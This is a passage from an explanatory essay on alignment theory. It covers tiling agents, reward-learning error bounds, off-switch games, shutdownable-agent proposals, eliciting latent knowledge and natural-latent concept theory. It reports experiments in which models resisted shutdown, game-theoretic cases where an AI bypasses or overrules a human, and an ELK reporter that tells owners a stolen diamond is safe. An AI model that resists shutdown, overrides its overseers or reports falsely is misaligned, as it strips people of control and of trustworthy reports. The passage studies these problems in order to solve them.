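Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that recalculates at that point will refuse, so before the toss it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict by choosing whatever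 the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

The paper's first theorem is about a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification is then worth the same as a plan with identical outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has made every decision in advance, which leaves no later self to trust, and because no realistic agent could do so much computing at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already argued that a tiling result should cover cases where an agent can't foresee its successor's choices.

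A second version of UDT is closer to that standard because it picks one action at a time, without knowing what it will do elsewhere. But this version can get stuck with a worse outcome than it could have had, which gives it a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it will press red now, although green both times would be best.

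The authors prove that this version tiles if such traps never arise, but they write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then replace this assumption with narrower ones. One is that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving another decision to its own later calculation as by fixing that decision now.

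*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, notes in its abstract that the theorem also requires logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No real machine is logically omniscient. The follow-up loosens the narrower assumption by allowing an error that, on average, disappears as the agent learns.

Demski acknowledges that this work is far removed from trained networks, and he expects it to be a long time before tiling results give engineers advice they couldn't have guessed. He also thinks researchers could completely solve the most tractable part, in which an AI with fixed values trusts its own successors, and still learn little about when people should trust an AI. In one project for MATS, he studies that question by modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one idealized learner and AI progress as another, and asking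 when the first should trust the second.

One reader of Demski's call for collaborators suggested that, since present-day learning algorithms don't rewrite themselves, researchers could treat the algorithm as fixed and study only what it produces. Demski answered that nobody knows how to rule out the possibility that training produces inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. If he is right, the problem also arises for systems whose designers never meant them to modify themselves.

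### Theorists outside the old team

Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, studies whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with something inside it that serves as a goal and a model of the world. Behaviour alone can't prove this, because a large enough table could list a good response to every situation without any goal or model. But such a table quickly becomes enormous. If a system receives twenty yes-or-no signals in a row, its table needs more than a million entries just for the last signal. Altair hopes to prove that a system that performs well in many environments, and is too small to be a table, must have some agent-like structure. Researchers would then have a reason to expect goals inside a capable network before anyone had found them. Dovetail also runs a fellowship for newcomers to agent foundations, a subject that takes years to learn.

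Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study agents that are part of the world they act in, starting from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It gives a program n bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself. It therefore treats its own thinking as happening outside the world and can't properly consider that a falling anvil might crush the machine it runs on.

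In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to turn such complaints into theorems. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations as a single history, and prove that failures of this kind still occur. MIRI researchers had worked on an earlier remedy called reflective oracles, which let an agent form hypotheses about itself and others like it. But as Demski explains, these oracles can foresee the output of any computation, including the agent's own, which nothing in our universe seems able to do. They also remove the hard part of tiling, because an agent can easily trust a successor whose every move it can foresee.

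The ILIAD conferences, held in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025, gave these scattered theorists somewhere to meet. They bring agent foundations together with learning theory and other mathematical approaches to alignment.

### A new home in 2026

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, has the money to pay them. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want better reasons to be confident that good behaviour in training will carry over to situations developers can't control. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once and use AI to speed up all of them. They hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

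Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's first large grant to the week of 10 July. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose chief executive called it Coefficient's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is about 240 times what SFF recommended for AFFINE across two rounds, though it will fund several other subjects as well as agent foundations.

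The new team's members are Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team.

The team wants to develop new theory for understanding minds. Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, and that AI developers can't yet do this. The team's first projects are on concepts (building on Eisenstat's theory of condensation), trust and legitimacy (continuing Demski's work), and better foundations for game theory.

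Gillen's team and its employer, Resolution, have somewhat different aims. Resolution expects some deep ideas from agent foundations to have more ordinary uses on top of existing language models. Gillen wants to protect curiosity as a motive, because without it researchers easily drift away from the confusions they most need to resolve. Resolution's structure should help, since it gives research directors substantial freedom over direction, culture and hiring. But Resolution said at its launch that it had no current plans to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, while Gillen's team intends to recruit experienced researchers first and interns and junior researchers later.

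Gillen joined partly to see whether AI can speed up the team's research, but he isn't sure how much it will help. He also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI more capable in general and shorten the time left. His best guess is that it won't, but he wrote that the team's arrival is not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

He thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. MIRI's leaders held similar views when they stopped funding agent foundations. Gillen's team has nevertheless decided that the knowledge is still worth accumulating, and it now has an employer willing to fund the work.

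## Specifying goals and keeping systems correctable

University researchers do most of the theoretical work on goal specification and corrigibility. Joar Skalse developed a theory of learned goals during his doctorate at Oxford. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) study machines that are uncertain about what people want. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sven Neth have published papers in *Philosophical Studies* about shutting down AI systems.

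It is less clear that they are working on the problem that worries pessimists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of research into agendas. Its companion page, *Orthodox Problems* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025), counts how many agendas address each problem on a list based on one David Dalrymple published in 2023. Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address the tendency of goal-directed agents to resist correction.

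The larger number is misleading. For example, the reviewers file activation engineering, which alters a model's internal signals to steer its behavior, under value specification. This technique may make a chatbot more polite, but it doesn't show how to state a goal that a strong optimizer can safely pursue. Reward learning theory, Skalse's subject, fits the category better because it studies what happens to the true goal when a system optimizes an approximation of it.

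### Why an accurate reward model can still mislead

Developers who can't write a goal down can try to learn it from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the system to score well on the reward model. If the reward model accurately predicts people's judgments when developers test it on examples it hasn't seen, it seems safe to optimize.

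Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and four colleagues, including Skalse, showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that does much worse than the best policy available, judged by the true objective.

A small version of the hospital scheduler shows why. Suppose the scheduler picks one plan, and every plan has a true worth between 0 and 1. Ordinary plans make up 999 of every 1,000 training examples, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining example is the plan that asks patients for more forms, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. The model's average error is 0.001. If the best ordinary plan is worth 0.9, a scheduler that maximizes the score will choose the forms plan and have a regret of 0.9. The forms plan barely affects the average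 error because it is rare in the data, but the scheduler picks the plan with the highest score however rare it is.

A low enough error would rule this out. Suppose each plan makes up at least a share p of the training data. If the average error is ε, no single score can be wrong by more than ε/p. The model might underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one, each by that much, so the regret is at most 2ε/p. If the rarest plan is one example in a thousand, the average error must be below 0.00005 for this bound to keep the regret below 0.1. With a million possible plans, p can't exceed one in a million, so the error must be below one twenty-millionth.

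For systems that take many actions in sequence, Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error in the reward model guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic training distributions under which a bad policy can look best. Developers often keep a system closer to the data by penalizing it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but similar failures can still occur. Developers therefore can't infer safety from a reward model's test score unless they also know what the data covered. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular chatbot will fail this way.

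In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse makes this result part of a larger programme. He asks which formal languages can express human goals, how close a learned goal has to be to the right one, and which learning methods reliably get that close. Even measuring closeness is difficult. If R is a reward function, 1,000 × R ranks all behaviour exactly as R does, although their values are far apart. But 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R have almost the same values and rank all behaviour in opposite orders. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) developed a family of measures that compare reward functions more sensibly. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues used one of these measures to work out how far a system can optimize an imperfect reward before it risks making the true one worse. The system stops there, even if it could raise its score further.

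Other results are discouraging. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, so it has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. Many people would take £50 today over £60 next month, yet prefer £60 in thirteen months to £50 in twelve. An algorithm that assumes people discount the future at a constant rate will infer their preferences wrongly. Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a very small error in the assumed discounting can make the inferred goal catastrophically wrong.

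Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could take only one to three years to develop if more people worked on it. He says few people do, and that his agenda doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers specified.

### The off-switch game

CHAI studies assistance games, in which a person and an AI act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it by watching her, asking questions and accepting corrections, without treating any learned reward as final. A chatbot trained on ratings can gain by hiding its mistakes from the rater, but an AI in an assistance game gains nothing this way, because its reward depends on what the person really wants.

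*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, it expects

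0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 90% chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 10% chance of being bad. If the robot defers to a human who always knows which case she is in, she approves the good action and blocks the bad one, so the robot expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. This gives the robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting without asking, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

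People make mistakes, however. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, she approves the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. The robot tolerates less human error as it grows more confident that the action is good. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops deferring once the human errs more than about 2 percent of the time.

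In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives an example in which the limit is about 1.2 percent. A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice and is 90 percent sure she would like it. It might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Designers could build the robot to ignore these possibilities, but it would then do badly at tasks that require understanding people.

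Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that learns from the human's answer can treat it as evidence and then decide for itself, while a robot that defers has to obey it. In the example with +10 and −20, suppose the human says no. Weighted by the probability of that answer, acting anyway gains 0.9 × 10 × e and loses 0.1 × 20 × (1 − e), a net gain of 11e − 2. The robot would therefore overrule a refusal when the error rate e is above 2/11, the same threshold above which it would rather not ask.

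He also doubts that every AI would value the information. The usual proof that free information can't make a decision worse on average assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for mistakes in its own reasoning.

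Even a loyal AI and a perfectly rational human can end up with the AI avoiding its off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an AI that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on just one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

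| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human can judge only by her own version. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The human then knows that a request for permission means the code is for version 2.0. She is better off by her own standards, even though the AI bypasses her in half the cases.

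If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and expect a payoff of 2. But partial remedies can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which this happens after the human learns more, and others in which it happens after the AI gains one more message it can send her. Designers may have to trade off the best expected outcome against a dependable off switch.

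### An assistant that learns the goal

Assistance games used to be too hard to solve except in tiny examples, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

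A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Their network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program modelled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

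To give the assistant a simulated person to practise with, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained a program to imitate them. They then added some planning so that the program built about as fast as the people did. With this simulated builder, the finished assistant placed about 26 percent of each house, and the builder needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper placed about 3 percent and saved the builder only four actions.

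Tests with real people had similar results. Each participant built the same house repeatedly, alone and with different helpers. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating one 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. If a participant broke a block because a wall was too tall, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the other excess blocks.

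These results count against the view that assistance games are hopelessly impractical, but the setting avoids the hardest part of specification because a house plan is an exact goal and a program can count the wrong blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models by having one model play the user and another judge whether the task succeeded. The judge would then need a reliable idea of success, and optimization would exploit any flaw in its judgment, as in the hospital example. The researchers also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

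### Agents that don't mind being switched off

The Minecraft game has no off switch, so it doesn't test whether such an assistant would accept one. Corrigibility researchers try directly to design agents that would. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and three colleagues set a broad standard in 2015. Their corrigible agent lets programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves their control as it develops. Thornley's narrower version requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, do nothing to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

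In 2024 Thornley proved that even this is hard to get from an agent with ordinary preferences. He assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the consequences of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

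He proposes removing the preference by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. For example, a delivery robot trained this way would prefer delivering five parcels to four on a day when someone shuts it down early, and fifty to forty on a full day. It would have no preference between a short day with five parcels and a full day with fifty.

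Having no preference between the two days is different from thinking them equally good. If the robot rated the short day exactly as good as a full day with fifty parcels and exactly as good as a full day with forty, it would have to rate the two full days as equal, and it would then have no reason to work. If it instead has no preference between the short day and either full day, it can still prefer delivering fifty parcels to forty.

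Now suppose that blocking the shutdown button would take long enough that the robot delivered one fewer parcel: four instead of five on a short day, and forty-nine instead of fifty on a full day. Blocking makes a full day more likely, but the robot doesn't count that as a benefit. It leaves the button alone because doing so is better for each length of day. The argument depends on blocking reducing deliveries. Otherwise, the robot would have no reason to prefer either option.

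Thornley and four colleagues tested part of the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). They trained simple agents to move around small grids, and the agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to do well in whichever they chose.

The main objection is that a more capable agent might not keep the gap in its preferences. The delivery robot doesn't mind swapping a full day with fifty parcels for a short day with five, or then swapping that for a full day with forty, but the two swaps leave it worse off by its own ranking. It can avoid this loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, which doesn't require a preference about length. But training, or the agent's reasoning about its own choices, might remove the gap entirely instead. If the robot came to prefer long days, it would again have a reason to block the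 button. Success with small agents on grids is little evidence about whether more capable agents would keep the gap.

Thorstad criticizes such research for the opposite reason to MIRI. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse, and that nobody has shown the danger is large enough to justify that loss of performance. An AI may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and some would count against resisting shutdown. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. The pessimists' argument therefore needs assumptions about what the AI values and how strongly.

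Experimental evidence partly supports each side. In a study published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

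Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. This is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but it doesn't address a system that understands the instruction and has a strong reason to disobey. Shutdown tests are becoming easier to produce. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into one.

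Max Harms has a more ambitious proposal, corrigibility as a singular target (CAST), which would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Such an AI would avoid the hospital scheduler's conflict between shortening its list and accepting shutdown. It would help with other tasks because the people in charge asked it to. But designers would still have to specify corrigibility, including the difference between informing an overseer and manipulating her. A small mistake there would matter a great deal, since the AI would have no other values to limit the damage.

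Harms has since criticized the proposal himself in *Serious Flaws in CAST*, which Arb Research lists among the work of 2025. He works at MIRI, so some research on this problem continued there after the agent foundations team left. Gillen, now on Resolution's team, also works on corrigibility and has written about an AI that shuts down when it detects that it is over-optimizing a proxy.

### What pessimists say is missing

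Yudkowsky has long objected that uncertainty gives an AI only a temporary reason to defer to people, because once it has learned all it can from them, it gains nothing by asking again. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch game supports his objection, since the robot tolerates fewer human errors as it grows more confident.

*The Off-Switch Game* mentions that an AI that knew exactly what people want wouldn't need an off switch, but an AI that is certain and wrong still would. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programmers' errors in setting up the range of possible goals can remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the true goal isn't in that range, more evidence can make the AI confident in a false one. Uncertainty therefore works as a safety measure only if the designers have already got part of the specification right.

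The complaint that nobody can apply agent foundations to a trained network also holds for these designs. Their mathematics assumes an agent with a particular reward, range of beliefs or gap in its preferences, and training may not produce such an agent. Neth grants for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a decision rule. A correctly stated goal must also refer to the right things in the network's model of the world.

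Skalse accepts much of this. He says inner alignment may be a bigger problem than the one he studies, though he isn't sure. He defends the work by arguing that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know how to do. He expects that developers who want to go further will eventually have to give a system something like a reward function and have it optimize in a large, open-ended domain. They will then need to know whether they can trust the method that produced the reward, and his theorems apply to that question whichever optimization algorithm they use.

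## Matching an AI's concepts to human ones

An AI can protect a diamond only if something in its model of the world represents the diamond. Its owners would also like to read that part of the model, since a clever enough plan could fool their cameras. In 2021, Christiano's research group, ARC, posed how to do this as a research problem. Wentworth and two former MIRI researchers, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, have worked on the underlying mathematics, including what a concept is and when two minds that model the same world must share one.

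### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery in combinations too complicated for its owners to follow. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether such predictions look good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

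If a thief takes the diamond and hangs a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks good. But the predictor must have represented the trick internally, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterward. To find out whether the diamond is still there, the owners add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and its tampering with the camera is obvious. They then have to hope that its answers will stay truthful in harder cases.

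This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator translates the facts in the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters score equally well. When the thief hangs up the picture, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

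Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,980.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues thought it dangerous to rely on adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they tested each proposal by looking for one plausible situation in which it would fail. This led them to see ontology identification as a crucial part of the problem, because the AI may explain the world with different variables from the ones people use. People also can't count on being able to understand the AI by studying it. ARC's call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes a gap between what gradient descent can learn and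 what people could discover with similar computing power through science they can understand.

Some entries that received honourable mentions in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward a reporter for giving answers that depend on what actually happens. If the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both situations, while the direct translator can give different ones. But a reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant detail that differs between the two situations. ARC has since tried other approaches to the same problem, beginning with the one in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

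### When a translation must exist

A direct translator can exist only if the AI's concepts can be translated into human ones. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions with different internal workings, so an AI could in principle predict everything correctly without using any human concept. In practice, different minds seem to converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is about finding conditions that guarantee this convergence.

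They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that the agent infers without observing it directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once Alice knows Λ, neither part tells her anything more about the other:

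P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition, redundancy, means that either part is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treats the first and last 500 flips as the two parts. The first half helps her predict the second, since 350 heads would suggest a heavily weighted coin. Once she knows the bias, the first half no longer helps, so the bias satisfies mediation. She can also estimate the bias from either half. If the probability of heads is p, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/500), which is at most about 0.02, so the two estimates will usually be close.

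The redundancy is only approximate, because 500 flips can't reveal the bias to ten decimal places. Alice can round the bias until either half almost always gives the same value, but if she rounds too much, the halves will share information that the rounded number leaves out. Redundancy would also fail badly if she treated each flip as a separate part, because a single flip reveals so little about the bias.

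Suppose Bob describes the coin by its shape and the distribution of metal inside it. His latent is much more detailed than Alice's, but anyone who knew it could calculate the bias. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from any latent of Bob's that makes the two parts independent. Bob's latent must contain whatever information the parts share, or they would still be informative about each other once he knew his latent. Since either part reveals the bias, the bias is among the information they share.

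They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could memorize the first 500 flips and use them as his latent, because once he knows them, he can't learn anything more about them from the second half. Alice can be sure of a translation from that model to her concept only if her concept can be worked out from the first half alone. Bob could instead have memorized the second half, so her concept has to satisfy redundancy, meaning it can be worked out from either half alone.

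If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

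But the theorem gives no method for finding the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The vault's owners have the same problem. The human simulator also computes its answers from the predictor's model, and nothing in the theorem ensures that training produces the direct translator instead. Many pairs of variables don't have even an approximate natural latent.

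If the search succeeded, its supporters could inspect an AI's concepts for signs of danger. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, they also hope to find the part of an AI that works like a goal and replace it with the AI's own concept of what its users value. Designers would then have to locate that concept rather than define it.

In January 2026, a former MIRI employee who had managed its communications team and helped with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* began working full time with Wentworth. Despite a solid technical background, the recruit spent the first part of the year mostly studying, and a few hours of Wentworth's explanations provided about a week of material. Wentworth had never properly written down many of his ideas, so one of the recruit's tasks was to write them down while waiting to hear about a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For now, anyone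 else who wants to continue this research depends heavily on access to Wentworth.

### Concepts as a well-organized library

A natural latent is a single packet of information, but people use thousands of concepts that overlap and build on one another. Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with the whole collection at once.

Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The clerk can follow any instructions perfectly and thinking effort doesn't count, so only the amount of text fetched matters. Suppose the desk answers questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Each subject needs 50 pages of its own, and both need the same 100 pages on differential equations.

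| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 200 | 200 |
| A complete notebook for each subject | 150 | 300 |
| A shared notebook on differential equations and a short one for each subject | 150 | 200 |

Ordinary data compression minimizes only total length, so it allows everything to go in one notebook. Condensation favours the shared notebook, which is also how a person would organize the material. In the mathematical version, each notebook is a latent and its number of pages is a quantity of information. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same material almost perfectly, their latents approximately correspond.

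The two theories are closely related, and the agreement result for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. But condensation also includes details that belong to only one part, which natural latents leave out, and concepts that some questions share and others don't. In the coin example, it puts the bias in a notebook that the clerk always fetches and the details of each flip in separate notebooks. Eisenstat also differs from Wentworth philosophically. He thinks Wentworth's theory suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent the world, and he would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming this. Demski comments that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect that preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct.

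Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. One example is a lamp with a switch at each end of a staircase. The lamp is on when one switch is up and the other is down, and each switch is equally likely to be in either position. A visitor can ask about either switch or about the lamp. No two of the three answers share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. But any two answers determine the third, so a visitor who asks all three questions needs only two bits of information, while the clerk has to fetch three.

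Demski also has reservations about the theory because it ignores how much computation an answer takes, which matters for any real mind, and because its results depend on a rather artificial rule about which notebooks the clerk fetches. One reader of the review asked why the theory was grounds for hope, when different AIs may organize their knowledge differently and forcing them to be interpretable might make them uncompetitive. The reply was that Eisenstat had proved agreement under some conditions, and that his kind of interpretability comes from making information easier to use. The reader remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, because they tend to rely on questionable assumptions that make their theorems easy to misread.

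*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two dice. If every die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, another good condensation should recover the same biases. Eisenstat calls such examples artificial and is looking for better ones. Even a simple random walk, in which a position moves up or down one step at a time, can be summarized in ways that don't match one for one. Two people might record the position at different moments, but a few of one person's records would still be enough to estimate each of the other's. A human concept might similarly correspond to a combination of several AI concepts, and a translator would have to find that combination.

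### Particles and temperature in one model

Translation also has to connect descriptions at different levels of detail. People describe a gas by its temperature, while a more detailed model might list the energy of every particle. Causal diagrams, the usual tool for showing which quantities influence which, can't properly represent both at once.

Suppose someone puts a slightly unreliable thermometer in the gas. If you know the temperature, learning the state of the particles doesn't help you predict the reading. If you know the state of every particle, you already know the temperature, so you learn nothing more about it from the reading. By the rules of causal diagrams, these two facts would imply that the reading is unrelated to both the particles and the temperature, which is absurd. The rules fail here because the particles determine the temperature.

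*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the diagram with a list of independent sources of chance. Every quantity has a history, the smallest set of sources needed to calculate it. Two quantities are structurally independent if their histories share no source. Temperature needs no special treatment, because it is a quantity whose history includes the sources behind all the particles.

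Two coin flips show how structural independence differs from statistical independence. If both coins are fair, knowing the first result doesn't change the probability that the two match. But if the second coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, heads on the first makes a match slightly more likely. The first result and whether the two match are structurally dependent because both depend on the first coin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two quantities are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every possible set of probabilities for the sources. They also prove this for cases where a third quantity is already known.

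Garrabrant had published an earlier form of this theory in 2021, while he was at MIRI. Unlike natural latents and condensation, the theory has no theorem about two agents who model the same world differently, and it doesn't identify which of the many possible quantities should count as concepts. It also doesn't determine what the sources are, because any set of probabilities has a trivial model with a single source. It provides a way to reason about human-level and finer quantities together after someone has chosen them. Garrabrant and colleagues were interested in applying it to neural networks but didn't develop that idea in the paper.

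### Looking for concepts in real networks

None of these theories has produced a working reporter for a language model, but experimenters have learned a good deal about the inside of networks without them. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2023 experiment in which sparse autoencoders found many features that people could interpret. They also cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common representations. Both results support the idea that minds trained on the same world come to share concepts. However, sparse autoencoders are less dependable than this suggests. Arb Research lists a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results from using them in practice and gave research on them a lower priority.

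The open research group EleutherAI notes on its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project page that the most common way to investigate what a model knows is still some variation on asking it. In the experiment that Aschenbrenner admired, researchers tried to avoid this by searching the model's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. But a human observer's beliefs are usually consistent in the same way, so consistency can't by itself distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

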